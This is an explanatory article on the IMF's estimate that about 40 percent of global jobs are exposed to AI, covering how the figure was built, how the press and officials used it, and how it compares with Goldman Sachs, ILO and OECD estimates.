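# The IMF's estimate that AI affects 40 percent of jobs: how it was received and criticised

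## What does the IMF's 40 percent figure count?

In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy, estimated that almost 40 percent of employment worldwide is exposed to artificial intelligence (AI). The estimate became one of the most repeated numbers in the debate on AI and work. In this research, exposure means the degree to which people could apply AI to the work of an occupation, whether that would help the worker, change the job or end it.

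The 40 percent figure comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), an IMF Staff Discussion Note. The IMF publishes these notes to invite comment and debate, and they give their authors' views, not necessarily those of the Fund. *Gen-AI* puts the share of jobs affected at about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.

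Economists who study technology and jobs usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A receptionist answers calls, greets visitors and keeps a diary, and a new technology may take over one of these tasks but not the others. The IMF note starts from this view, but the index behind its 40 percent figure uses a more basic unit, the abilities a job requires, such as oral comprehension or finger dexterity.

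### Scoring the occupations

The index is the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built from two lists. The first contains ten applications of AI. Four deal with language: translation, speech recognition, reading comprehension and language modelling (predicting or imitating human language). Three deal with pictures: recognising the objects in them, answering questions about them and generating new ones. The other three are video games, board games such as chess, and recognising instruments in music. The second list contains 52 human abilities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform judged how closely each application relates to each ability, giving every pair a score between 0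 and 1.

Adding up the ten scores for an ability j gives that ability's exposure:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the relatedness of application i to ability j. If all ten scores were 0.5, the ability would have an exposure of 5. The score of an occupation k is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L stands for the prevalence of the ability in the occupation and I for its importance, both from O*NET. An invented job might need only oral comprehension, with an exposure of 6, and physical strength, with an exposure of 2. It would score 5.6 if comprehension had nine tenths of the weight and 2.4 if strength did.

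The division in the formula moves surgeons from third place among all occupations to 387th, and physicists from fourth to 61st. Surgeons score so high without it because surgery draws on many abilities at once. The scores are then rescaled so that the average occupation is at zero. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries score highest and dancers lowest, with roofers and bricklayers also near the bottom. Felten and colleagues stress that the index does not show whether AI will replace people in these jobs or assist them.

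The IMF's "Gen-AI" note relies on the AIOE, an index published in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The index covers language modelling and image generation, but gives each the same weight as video games. This seems to do little harm to its ranking of jobs. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, report a correlation of 0.95, across broad US occupation groups, between the AIOE and a later index made specifically for large language models. But the AIOE cannot support claims about how much AI can do, because its formula does not distinguish a model that finishes sentences from one that completes a day's programming without help.

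### From a score to 40 percent

Cazzaniga and colleagues classed an occupation as high-exposure if its AIOE score was above the median. They then used employment figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, to calculate the share of workers in those occupations. Their averages for groups of countries give more weight to countries with more working-age people.

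The note does not make it quite clear how many countries the figure covers. Its text gives 142, but its annex lists 125 for the headline chart: 32 advanced economies, 56 emerging markets and 37 low-income countries. A separate chart, on employment in the digital sector, does cover 142. Because countries are weighted by population, the difference should matter only if some of the missing ones have large populations.

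The choice of the median matters more, because it puts about half of all occupation titles in the high-exposure group however good or bad AI may be. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, October 2023), the IMF working paper that introduced the exposure method, calculates percentiles over occupation titles, not workers, so a title with ten million workers counts the same as one with ten thousand. If the world's workers were spread evenly over the titles, the headline figure would have been 50 percent. The actual figure of 40 percent indicates that somewhat more of them are in the less exposed half of the list, which includes farm and manual jobs. The 60 percent figure for advanced economies indicates that more workers there are in the more exposed half, which includes office jobs.

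An invented economy with six occupations shows what follows from this.

| Occupation | Share of workers (percent) | Score today | Score after AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Clerks | 15 | 8 | 13 |
| Teachers | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Shop assistants | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Farm workers | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Roofers | 10 | 2 | 7 |

The median of today's scores is 6. Accountants, clerks and teachers score above it, and together they make up 40 percent of workers. If AI improved by the same amount for every job, raising each score by 5, the median would rise to 11. The same three occupations would be above it, so the share would still be 40 percent. If the threshold had stayed at 6, the share would be 100 percent.

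So the figure depends on how jobs rank against one another, not on how much AI can do. General progress in AI would not change it. But if AI became especially useful in shops, and shop assistants overtook teachers in the ranking, the share would rise to 60 percent. If 5 percent of all workers moved from farm work to clerical jobs, it would rise to 45 percent. Splitting the farm workers into three job titles, without changing anyone's work, would lower the median to 4, put shop assistants above it and raise the share to 70 percent.

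Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledged the problem, writing that the AIOE is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the absolute number of exposed workers. They thought attempting one would be imprudent given how fast AI was moving. Three months later, all five, with three co-authors, published the note whose summary contained the words "Almost 40 percent of global employment is exposed to AI". The note repeats further in that the measure is only relative, but it also describes low-exposure occupations as having "minimal or no potential for AI application". A score below the median cannot establish that, because it shows only that half the other occupations score higher.

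A small change in score can move a job near the median between the high-exposure and low-exposure groups. Surgeons sit at the 52nd percentile of the original index, but the working paper puts them in the low-exposure group, while the note names them as an example of high exposure. The most likely reason is that the IMF had to convert US occupation codes into international ones and averaged scores where the codes did not match, which could have shifted the surgeons' score slightly.

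### Judges and clerks

The note adds a second score to the AIOE for complementarity, which measures how far an occupation's setting and skill needs make AI likely to assist workers instead of replacing them. Its usual example compares judges with clerical workers. Judges are highly exposed because AI can read and summarise legal texts, but society is unlikely to let a machine make rulings unsupervised, so AI will probably make judges more productive. Clerical workers are also highly exposed but have much lower complementarity, so they face a higher risk of displacement, meaning the loss of a job or of paid tasks to AI.

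Pizzinelli and colleagues built the complementarity score from O*NET as well, using parts of the database that the AIOE leaves out. They chose eleven features of the work setting, such as the consequences of an error, responsibility for other people's health, face-to-face contact and work outdoors. They added the amount of education and training a job requires, reasoning that long training leaves room to teach people how to use AI. They sorted the twelve items into six groups and averaged the groups. Scores range from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. They again used the median, 0.58, to divide high scores from low ones.

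This part of the method relies heavily on judgement, as its authors say. They chose the features according to where they thought societies would insist on a human. They recalculated the score without each of the six groups in turn and concluded that it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. The test doesn't show whether patients in 2030 will still want a human diagnosis, and the working paper predicts that the protection will weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. The note makes a similar point about low-income countries, where trained doctors are scarce and patients may welcome a medical consultation with AI.

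Combining the two scores gives the shares below. The last column is a calculation from the note's figures.

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity (percent of employment) | High exposure, low complementarity (percent of employment) | Low-complementarity part of all high-exposure jobs (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 55 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 60 |
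| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 69 |

According to the note's summary, AI may hurt about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies, while the rest could gain. That split is roughly right for those economies but not for the worldwide 40 percent, because low-complementarity jobs clearly outnumber high-complementarity ones in the other two country groups. Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but a smaller proportion of those jobs are protected by high complementarity.

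Individual countries can differ considerably from their group's average. Using detailed labour surveys, Pizzinelli and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of workers in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa were in high-exposure occupations, split about evenly between high and low complementarity. In India, 14 percent of workers were in high-exposure occupations with high complementarity and 12 percent in those with low. Using the same kind of measures, Cucio and Hennig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, rated about a third of Filipino workers as highly exposed and some 60 percent of those as highly complementary. None of these countries has the 16 to 24 split of the emerging-market average. This may be partly because the average uses much broader occupation groups than the country studies, and partly because it gives weight to China, which is not among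 the countries with detailed surveys.

The pattern is steadier within countries. In the six countries with detailed data, Cazzaniga and colleagues found that people with more education were more exposed. Women were also more exposed than men in most of these countries, though not in India, where many women farm. Low-complementarity jobs are spread fairly evenly across the wage scale, while high-complementarity jobs are concentrated at the top. This differs from earlier waves of automation, which hit the middle of the wage scale hardest. A relative index suits findings like these because they compare groups of workers and don't depend on an absolute level of exposure.

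### What the authors leave out

Cazzaniga and colleagues call their measure static as well as relative. It takes today's jobs and tasks and assumes that no sector grows or shrinks, so they consider the results more useful for the short to medium term. The measure also treats all workers in an occupation as if AI would affect them alike, although a lawyer who uses AI well and one who refuses it may have very different careers.

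The framework also leaves out adoption, the actual use of AI by firms and workers. It does not estimate how quickly firms will adopt AI, how the cost will compare with the gain, or whether the necessary infrastructure exists. Infrastructure alone can make a large difference. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) reports that 12 percent of jobs in Mali are exposed to generative AI on the ILO's index, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, so about 1.2 percent of workers are both exposed and connected.

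The figure also leaves out growth in demand, which affects whether AI adds or removes jobs. If AI makes the whole economy more productive, people may spend more and firms may hire more, including in jobs that AI partly does. But according to a footnote in the IMF's note, higher productivity in a well-protected job could reduce the number of people needed for it. If AI lets a lawyer draft twice as many contracts and clients want no more than before, fewer lawyers will be needed to draft them. Neither a high nor a low complementarity rating therefore shows whether a particular worker will keep their job.

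### The same job in different countries

The global figure also depends heavily on the assumption that an occupation consists of the same tasks everywhere. O*NET describes American jobs, so the IMF had to assume this to apply O*NET's scores to Ethiopia or Vietnam. The note lists the assumption among its caveats. Pizzinelli and colleagues defend it in a footnote, arguing that countries use different equipment but that this rarely changes the essential activities of an occupation. Where it does, they argue, the job is usually classified differently. A factory worker without machinery, for example, is classified as a manufacturing labourer rather than a machine operator.

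That defence is fair for factory work but weaker for the office jobs that dominate the high-exposure group, where a clerk who uses a computer and one who uses a paper ledger have the same job title.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the assumption with surveys of what workers actually do, including how often they read professional journals, use spreadsheets, give presentations or do long spells of physical work. They first used American respondents to find which answers go with which O*NET abilities. Their survey-based scores closely matched the original AIOE in the United States, with a correlation of 0.91 across broad occupation groups. They then applied the same mapping to workers in 53 countries and used statistical prediction to extend the results to 55 more.

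The three economists found that exposure in low-income countries was about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries. When they used the original AIOE, which lets countries differ only in their mix of occupations, the least developed countries were only about 0.5 below the United States. Differences in tasks within occupations explained 78 percent of the variation between countries, more than twice as much as the occupational mix. The gap was especially wide among managers, professionals and technicians, and computer use at work explained more of it than any other factor in most versions of the analysis. The economists conclude that the IMF note overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries.

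Gmyrek and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an ILO working paper, but started from an index of generative AI exposure built on some 30,000 tasks from Poland's national classification of occupations. They compared how much analytical, interpersonal and manual work people in equally exposed jobs do across 46 countries. Workers in poorer countries did markedly less non-routine analysis, the work generative AI affects most. After they adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped well down the country ranking, and Japan and Singapore moved up.

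The two studies are not fully independent, since both draw on the same two families of surveys. The survey used for most of the poorer countries covers only towns and cities, and much of it dates from before 2015. Both teams also left out skilled farm workers to keep countries comparable. Gmyrek and colleagues had to infer what tasks jobs in those countries involve from answers about computer use, so lower computer use there is partly built into their result. Still, two indices with different origins agree on the direction of the difference, and computer use matters to where people could apply AI.

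It is harder to say how far this lowers the IMF's numbers. A gap in standard deviations can't be converted directly into percentage points of employment, because the share of exposed jobs depends on the cutoff chosen once every country has its own scores. If the cutoff stayed at the American median, the 26 percent for low-income countries and the 40 percent for emerging markets would both probably fall, and so would the world figure. A new median across all countries' jobs would be lower, which could put some more occupations in rich countries above it. The objection applies less to the 60 percent for advanced economies. Gmyrek and colleagues found that the content of work changes with exposure in much the same way across seven countries with finely coded data, six in Europe plus Chile.

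## How have the press, policymakers and economists used the figure?

The IMF released the note on Sunday, 14 January 2024, the day before political and business leaders gathered in Davos for the World Economic Forum. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, presented the findings in a blog post the same day, and several news organisations based their coverage on her post rather than on the note itself.

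Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote that almost 40 percent of global employment "is exposed to AI". Georgieva (2024), in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, repeated this in the body of her post. But in the line under the title, she wrote that AI "will affect almost 40 percent of jobs", "replacing some and complementing others". This turned exposure, which is only a possibility, into a forecast that AI will affect these jobs and replace some of them.

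Further down she was more careful, writing that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit from AI, while in the other half AI might take over key tasks, which could lower wages and hiring. She added that "in the most extreme cases, some of these jobs may disappear." The note describes the worst case less vividly, as a fall in demand for a whole occupation, though it also mentions that some job roles might disappear.

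### The first headlines

CNN's headline, *'Jobs may disappear'*, quoted Georgieva's warning alongside the 40 percent figure, but she was writing about extreme cases among half of the exposed jobs in rich countries. The article itself quoted the warning in full and reported that about half of the affected jobs in richer economies might benefit.

AFP interviewed Georgieva before she left for Davos and led with the 60 percent figure for advanced economies. It kept the split between jobs helped and jobs harmed, but wrote that half "will be negatively affected", where the note uses "may". The Guardian's fuller account, *AI Will Affect 40% of Jobs, Probably Worsen Inequality* (2024), reported that half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might suffer and explained why surgeons and judges are safer than telemarketers. The headline of the BBC's report, *AI to hit 40% of jobs and worsen inequality,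 IMF says* (Liang, 2024), was harsher than its text. According to the version in The Financial Gazette, a Zimbabwean newspaper, workers in half of the affected jobs in advanced economies "can expect to benefit", which is also firmer than the note.

Of these early reports, only Xinhua's *IMF chief says AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide* (2024) left out the split between exposed jobs that could benefit from AI and those it could replace. The Chinese state news agency quoted Georgieva on both higher growth and the replacement of jobs.

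### From "tsunami" to "slow-moving tsunami"

In May 2024, at a public discussion in Zurich with Thomas Jordan, then head of the Swiss central bank, Georgieva said AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami". The Sri Lankan outlet Ada Derana reported that she said AI was likely to affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide "in the next two years".

The two-year horizon is doubtful because it appears in the reporter's paraphrase, not in a direct quotation. Fox Business and Confino (2024), in *AI will hit the labor market like a 'tsunami,' IMF chief warns*, gave the same percentages from the same event without it. The organiser, SIAF, promised a recording but put no transcript on its event page. Georgieva may have said it, but she could not have taken it from the note, which describes the pace of adoption as difficult to foresee.

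Confino's article in Fortune magazine also gave the figure more authority than the original note had. He described the January report as the work of Georgieva, the head of the IMF, apparently confusing her blog post with the note, which was a staff paper that carried a disclaimer. He also presented the estimate as a prediction, writing that the report "forecasted" an impact on 40 percent of jobs, and left out the split.

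Georgieva repeated the tsunami comparison at Davos in January 2026. The Nigerian broadcaster Arise TV quoted her as expecting 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 percent globally, to be "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed" over the coming years. Bove (2026), in *'Wake up, AI is for real'*, reported that about half of the exposed workers could benefit, but applied this share to the global figure as well, when it fits only advanced economies.

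By then Georgieva's main worry had moved from older workers to younger ones. In 2024 she had written that the young might find it easier to use AI, while older workers could struggle to adapt. At Davos two years later she warned that AI was removing the tasks that usually make up entry-level jobs, making it harder for young people to get a good start. The 40 percent figure doesn't show which view is right, because the measure doesn't distinguish between trainees and veterans in the same occupation. She also expected a squeeze on middle-class workers whose jobs AI does not make more productive. The next day, however, Bove reported her argument that higher pay at the top could spill over to every income level.

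The IMF and the World Bank held their annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. The Irish Times' *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (2026) quoted Georgieva as calling AI a "tsunami nonetheless". According to Geo News' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), she said AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate 40 percent of jobs over time.

Her other remarks that week were less gloomy. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*, quoted her as saying, "Burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people." She thought AI was shifting demand for workers, though she acknowledged that this might change. Four days later, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, she called the net effect on jobs positive but complained that much of the new service work pays little.

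Fore linked the 40 percent to the IMF's latest World Economic Outlook, published that day. But on 15 October, in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) linked it to the January 2024 note and returned to the word "exposed". So the number in the October headlines was almost three years old. Its age is easy to miss because a relative measure does not rise as AI improves.

In the same post, Georgieva wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, but that employers in Asia were seeking fewer people for highly exposed occupations. If she did give a two-year horizon in Zurich, it had ended five months earlier. The lack of an apparent impact wouldn't necessarily make the forecast wrong, since AI can change the content of a job without changing total employment, but it would be hard to say what could have proved it wrong.

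### A wrong headline and a missing three points

The clearest error came from the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust, in a story that the news site allAfrica republished as *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026). The story itself correctly gives 40 percent for the world and 60 percent for advanced economies, but the headline applies the 60 percent figure to the whole world.

The story also gives 23 percent for low-income countries, while the note gives 26. In January 2026 the brokerage site iTiger still reported Georgieva as saying 25 to 26 percent. Her blog post of 15 October gives no figure for low-income countries, but it links to the 2024 note for the global number, which suggests that the IMF had not made a general revision. The IMF may have recalculated this one share, Georgieva may have misspoken, or the reporter may have misheard her. There isn't enough evidence to tell which,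 and only the 26 percent figure has a published method.

Daily Trust's explanation of the number is a bigger problem than the three points. It reported Georgieva as saying that exposure was lower in poor countries because they were adopting AI more slowly. But the note's measure reflects the mix of jobs, not adoption, so faster adoption would not by itself change these countries' scores.

### What policymakers did with it

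The IMF itself has made the most use of the figure. In her 2024 post, Georgieva called for "comprehensive social safety nets" and retraining for vulnerable workers. Cazzaniga and colleagues recommended both for all economies. They also advised richer countries to invest in innovation and regulation, and poorer ones to start with digital infrastructure and skills. They based this division on a second index, which ranks 125 countries by preparedness for AI, with Singapore, the United States and Denmark at the top.

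The argument for retraining rests on a part of the note that reporters mostly passed over, which examines how workers in Britain and Brazil changed jobs in the past. University graduates had moved fairly easily from the kinds of jobs that AI now threatens to the kinds it is likely to assist. People without higher education had moved less. This supports retraining better than the 40 percent figure does, because it identifies people who may have trouble finding other work. But it doesn't show that training courses would have helped those who didn't move.

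In 2026, Georgieva again recommended unemployment insurance and retraining, and added that taxes should neither favour automation too much nor hold it back. She also wanted firms to remain free to hire the people they need while governments support displaced workers. Her tax advice reflected a concern that AI could move income from wages to capital, leaving governments with less revenue just as more people need help.

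In a summary of the IMF's note, the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform said that lower-skilled occupations were much more likely to feel AI's effects. This is nearly the opposite of the note's finding that graduates are more exposed than other workers. The summary may have confused two findings, since people with less education are less exposed but may find it harder to change jobs. A government that relied on the summary could aim its training at the wrong occupations.

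Other officials in Bangkok based their arguments on their own countries' experience or on history. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, asked governments to deal with falling demand for new graduates and warned of a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI with freer trade, which brought an overall gain while millions of people lost their livelihoods. His comparison is a useful qualification to Georgieva's remark about a positive net effect, because a rise in total employment may not help the people who lost their jobs.

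### What economists made of it

The World Bank paper *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) cited the IMF's 40 percent figure and applied the same AIOE index to more detailed data. The data came from labour surveys conducted in 25 countries between 2014 and 2023, covering about 3 million workers who represent a population of 3.5 billion. All the countries except the United States and Chile have low or middle incomes.

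Their surveys distinguish up to 572 occupations, compared with 49 in a coarser version of the same classification. The finer detail captures differences within farming that a single category for farm work would miss. Nearly half of agricultural workers in the United States are production managers, while nearly half of those in low-income countries are subsistence farmers or crop labourers. On a scale where dancers score 0 and financial managers 100, agricultural workers average 41 in the United States and 27 in low-income countries.

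Average exposure for all workers was 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries, 49 in upper-middle-income countries and about 62 in high-income countries. Exposure also varied within income groups. Tanzania and Mongolia are both lower-middle-income countries, but Tanzania scored 39 and Mongolia 54.

Demombynes and colleagues rated 12 percent of workers in low-income countries and 15 percent in lower-middle-income countries as highly exposed. The IMF's figure for low-income countries is much higher, at 26 percent, but the IMF counted everything above the median score, while the World Bank economists divided the scores into four bands and counted only the top one. The different cutoffs must explain some of the gap, and perhaps most of it.

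The three economists consider their own estimates for poorer countries an upper limit, because the index is based on American versions of each job. They also found that about 41 percent of workers in low-income countries had no electricity at home. They used home access as a proxy for electricity at work, and estimated it where surveys had no data. They stress that exposure is not job loss. Yet in their conclusion they describe high-income countries as having "more than one in two workers exposed, 62 percent", which mistakes an average score of 62 for a share of workers, as headline writers also do.

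A commentary from The Next Wave Futures, republished by The Good Men Project, questioned the note's assumptions. Its writer, a self-described lay reader of this research, thought 40 percent was high because estimates had been falling since 2013, when Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of American jobs at risk of computerisation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could take over, while the IMF's figure includes jobs that AI may improve.

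The writer accuses the IMF's economists of misunderstanding what judges do, but if judging involves much more than handling texts, that is a further reason to expect judges to keep their jobs, as the economists predict. The writer also doubts that AI would reduce the need for refuse collectors or nursery staff, but the note's main examples of threatened workers are clerks and telemarketers, and the economists think complementarity hardly matters for jobs with little exposure. The writer's complaint about the on/off categories is more convincing. The writer would prefer something like a five-point scale, which would give less weight to small differences near the median.

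The commentary's best point is about inequality, which many headlines mentioned alongside the 40 percent figure. To simulate AI's effects on incomes, Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed that workers' share of national income would fall by 5.5 percentage points, based on Britain's experience from 1980 to 2014. The writer objects that privatisation, weaker unions and the move of production to Asia caused much of Britain's fall. Cazzaniga and colleagues mention trade and weaker unions, but treat them as less important than automation. If they are wrong, their simulations may exaggerate how much AI moves income from workers to owners, though the 40 percent estimate would not change.

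### Did the IMF's leadership encourage the alarm?

The same writer suspects that the IMF wanted attention, and takes Georgieva's signature on the blog post as a sign of it. We can only guess at her motives. But her word "tsunami" is a poor description of the note's findings, which suggest that half of the people affected could benefit. She also changed "exposed" to "will affect", which made the figure sound like a forecast before any journalist reported it.

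However, she never claimed that 40 percent of jobs would disappear, and she repeatedly mentioned the possible gains. She told AFP that AI was "a little scary" but also "a tremendous opportunity for everyone". The Daily Tribune's longer version of the interview, *IMF chief says AI holds risks, 'tremendous opportunity' for global economy*, gave both equal space in its headline. The IMF newsletter that promoted her post described the net effect as difficult to foresee. In August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026), she still spoke of "significant unknowns".

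The charge is therefore fair about her choice of words, but not about her message as a whole. However, her caveats dealt with whether AI would help or harm the exposed workers, and she hardly explained how the IMF had counted them. In her 2024 post, she wrote that AI might benefit half of the exposed jobs in rich countries, but did not mention that the measure of exposure was only relative.

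## How does the figure compare with those of Goldman Sachs, the ILO and the OECD?

About 3.5 billion people worldwide have jobs, so the IMF's 40 percent is about 1.4 billion people. Ten months before the IMF's note, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published an estimate equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs, less than a quarter as many. The ILO estimated that only about 2 percent of the world's workers are in jobs that AI could automate. These estimates count different things, so they need not contradict one another.

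### Goldman Sachs: adding up portions of work

The 300 million comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), in which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues examined generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They started with 39 work activities from O\*NET and judged that AI could take on 13 of them, including processing information, scheduling and keeping records. They assumed that AI could do these activities only up to level 4 on O\*NET's difficulty scale, which runs from 1 to 7. In data analysis, working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care in every American hospital is level 6.

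For each occupation, the economists estimated the share of the workload that AI could take over by adding up the activities it could perform, giving more weight to important and complex ones. They assumed that AI could not automate jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. The share averaged 25 percent across all American workers, with 46 percent in office and administrative support and 6 percent in construction. In the euro area, the average was 24 percent. To extend the estimate to the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies, which gave 18 percent of the world's work.

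Suppose AI could do only a quarter of the work of each of eight people in an office. Goldman's method counts this as the equivalent of two full-time jobs. The IMF's method counts all eight people if their occupation ranks above the median for exposure to AI, and none if it ranks below.

The global figures are compatible in the same way. If AI could do a little over a fifth of the work of 1.4 billion people, and none of anyone else's, that work would be equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs.

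However, the bank's economists do not show how they got from 18 percent to 300 million jobs. Eighteen percent of 3.5 billion jobs is 630 million, more than twice the published number. A total of 300 million would be 18 percent of only about 1.7 billion jobs, so the economists may have counted only some countries or converted part-time work into full-time jobs. Even 630 million would be compatible with the IMF's estimate, since it would mean that AI could do 45 percent of the work of those 1.4 billion people.

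The Goldman Sachs economists did not expect 300 million people to lose their jobs. To illustrate the possible effects, they assumed that AI would replace workers where it could do at least half of their work, and assist them where it could do 10 to 49 percent. On that assumption, AI would replace 7 percent of American workers, assist 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected.

They also tested how much their limit on difficulty mattered. When they assumed much more powerful AI, the American share rose only from 25 to 27 percent, probably because the list of 13 activities stayed the same. It rose to 35 percent when they combined AI with robots.

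### Goldman's later estimates

The bank's later forecasts of displacement are much smaller than 300 million, but they are close to the 7 percent in the original paper. According to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), widespread adoption could displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, or 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong based this estimate on how repetitive the tasks are in more than 800 occupations and how much harm an AI error could do. If AI's existing uses spread through the economy and firms cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, 2.5 percent of employment would be at risk.

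In June 2026 Briggs raised the forecast to about 9 percent, or 15 million workers over ten years. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* attributes the new number to a different method, based on the flow of workers out of existing jobs, so the increase does not by itself show that AI had become more of a threat. The PYMNTS headline is harsher than the forecast, because many of these workers may find other jobs. In June, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Briggs first spoke of workers "reallocated to new positions", but by October he was calling them displaced.

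The fairest comparison uses figures from one country. If the 15 million people Goldman expects AI to displace are 9 percent of American workers, the country has about 167 million workers. The exposed quarter of their work would equal some 42 million full-time jobs, or roughly three for every displaced worker.

Goldman Sachs has found far fewer job losses so far. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the bank counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, equivalent to about one American worker in 800. The count misses firms that stop hiring without announcing layoffs, but the bank's broader estimates are also modest. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimated that AI had reduced American job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, after allowing for jobs that AI helped to create,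 up from the bank's June estimate of about 11,000 a month.

### The ILO: automation or assistance

For its 2023 study of generative AI, the ILO had OpenAI's GPT-4 score how far AI could perform the tasks in each occupation. The researchers considered an occupation open to automation if nearly all its tasks scored high. They considered it open to assistance if the average score was lower but the scores varied widely, since AI could take some tasks and leave the rest to the worker.

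About 2 percent of the world's employment was open to automation and about 13 percent to assistance. Clerical work was the only broad group with high exposure. GPT-4 rated 24 percent of clerical tasks as highly exposed and another 58 percent as moderately exposed.

Such a strict test also widens the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) put the share of highly exposed jobs at 5.5 percent in high-income countries and 0.4 percent in low-income ones, a ratio of almost 14 to 1. The IMF's figures, 60 percent for advanced economies and 26 percent for low-income countries, differ by a factor of little more than two. Jobs that consist almost entirely of tasks AI can do are mostly office jobs, and poor countries have few of them.

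In 2025 Paweł Gmyrek and other researchers published a new index as ILO Working Paper 140, this time using human judgement as well as an AI model. They asked 1,640 workers how far technology could automate tasks from Poland's national list of occupations. According to Aix-Marseille University's summary, they compared the answers with another survey and with several rounds of discussion among international experts. They then used these judgements to build an AI assistant, which scored the tasks in the international classification of occupations.

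*Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) sorts exposed occupations into four levels. About 25 percent of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the highest level. Women and workers in high-income countries are more exposed. The 25 percent figure is closer than the IMF's 40 percent to what most readers probably want to know, which is how many people have jobs that generative AI could affect. It can also rise as AI improves, because the scores describe what AI could do rather than how an occupation ranks against others.

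Using several kinds of raters makes sense because each has its own weaknesses. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) warns that workers may misjudge a technology because they fear it or don't know it well, while AI models may overestimate their own abilities. The 2025 method lets people correct the model, but the final scores still come from AI.

### The OECD: from automation risk to capability gaps

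The OECD reported in its *Employment Outlook 2023* that 27 percent of employment in its member countries was in occupations at the highest risk of automation. Experts judged which of about 100 skills and abilities machines could easily replace, and an occupation was classed as high-risk if it relied on more than 25 of these. The estimate covered all automation technologies, including robots, so it does not show how much work is exposed to AI alone. The OECD's 38 members are also mostly rich countries, for which the IMF's figure is 60 percent rather than 40.

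*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) instead compares AI's abilities in nine areas, including language, social interaction and vision, with the requirements of roughly 900 occupations. It uses five-level scales that OECD staff developed with more than 50 outside experts. The top level represents full human ability. In 2025 the OECD placed AI between levels 2 and 3 across these scales.

The OECD's AI Capability Gap index combines the differences between the levels a job requires in areas such as social interaction and the levels AI has reached. If a job required level 4 in social interaction and AI had reached level 2, the gap in that area would be two levels. A lower index number means higher exposure. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work has the lowest gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks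 but could there be an upside?* gives values of 2.0 for production jobs, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services.

Goldman's economists also ranked office work as the most exposed to AI, but they put legal work second, with 44 percent of its tasks exposed, and production near the bottom, with 9 percent. Their ranking differs from the OECD's partly because the OECD includes robotics and machine vision, which matter in factories. The OECD also considers how close AI comes to meeting all of a job's requirements, including judgement and responsibility. A lawyer adds to Goldman's total if AI can draft their contracts, even if it can't represent clients in court. The IMF's economists account for such limits with a separate complementarity score.

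The OECD's scales can show progress over time only if experts keep the ratings of AI up to date. Unless the OECD revised its 2025 ratings for the 2026 measure, the measure probably overstates the gaps for today's systems.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | What it counts | Technology | Countries | Who or what did the rating | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cazzaniga and colleagues for the IMF, 2024 | People in high-exposure occupations | Ten AI applications, including games | World | Gig workers | Score above the median occupation | 40 percent of employment |
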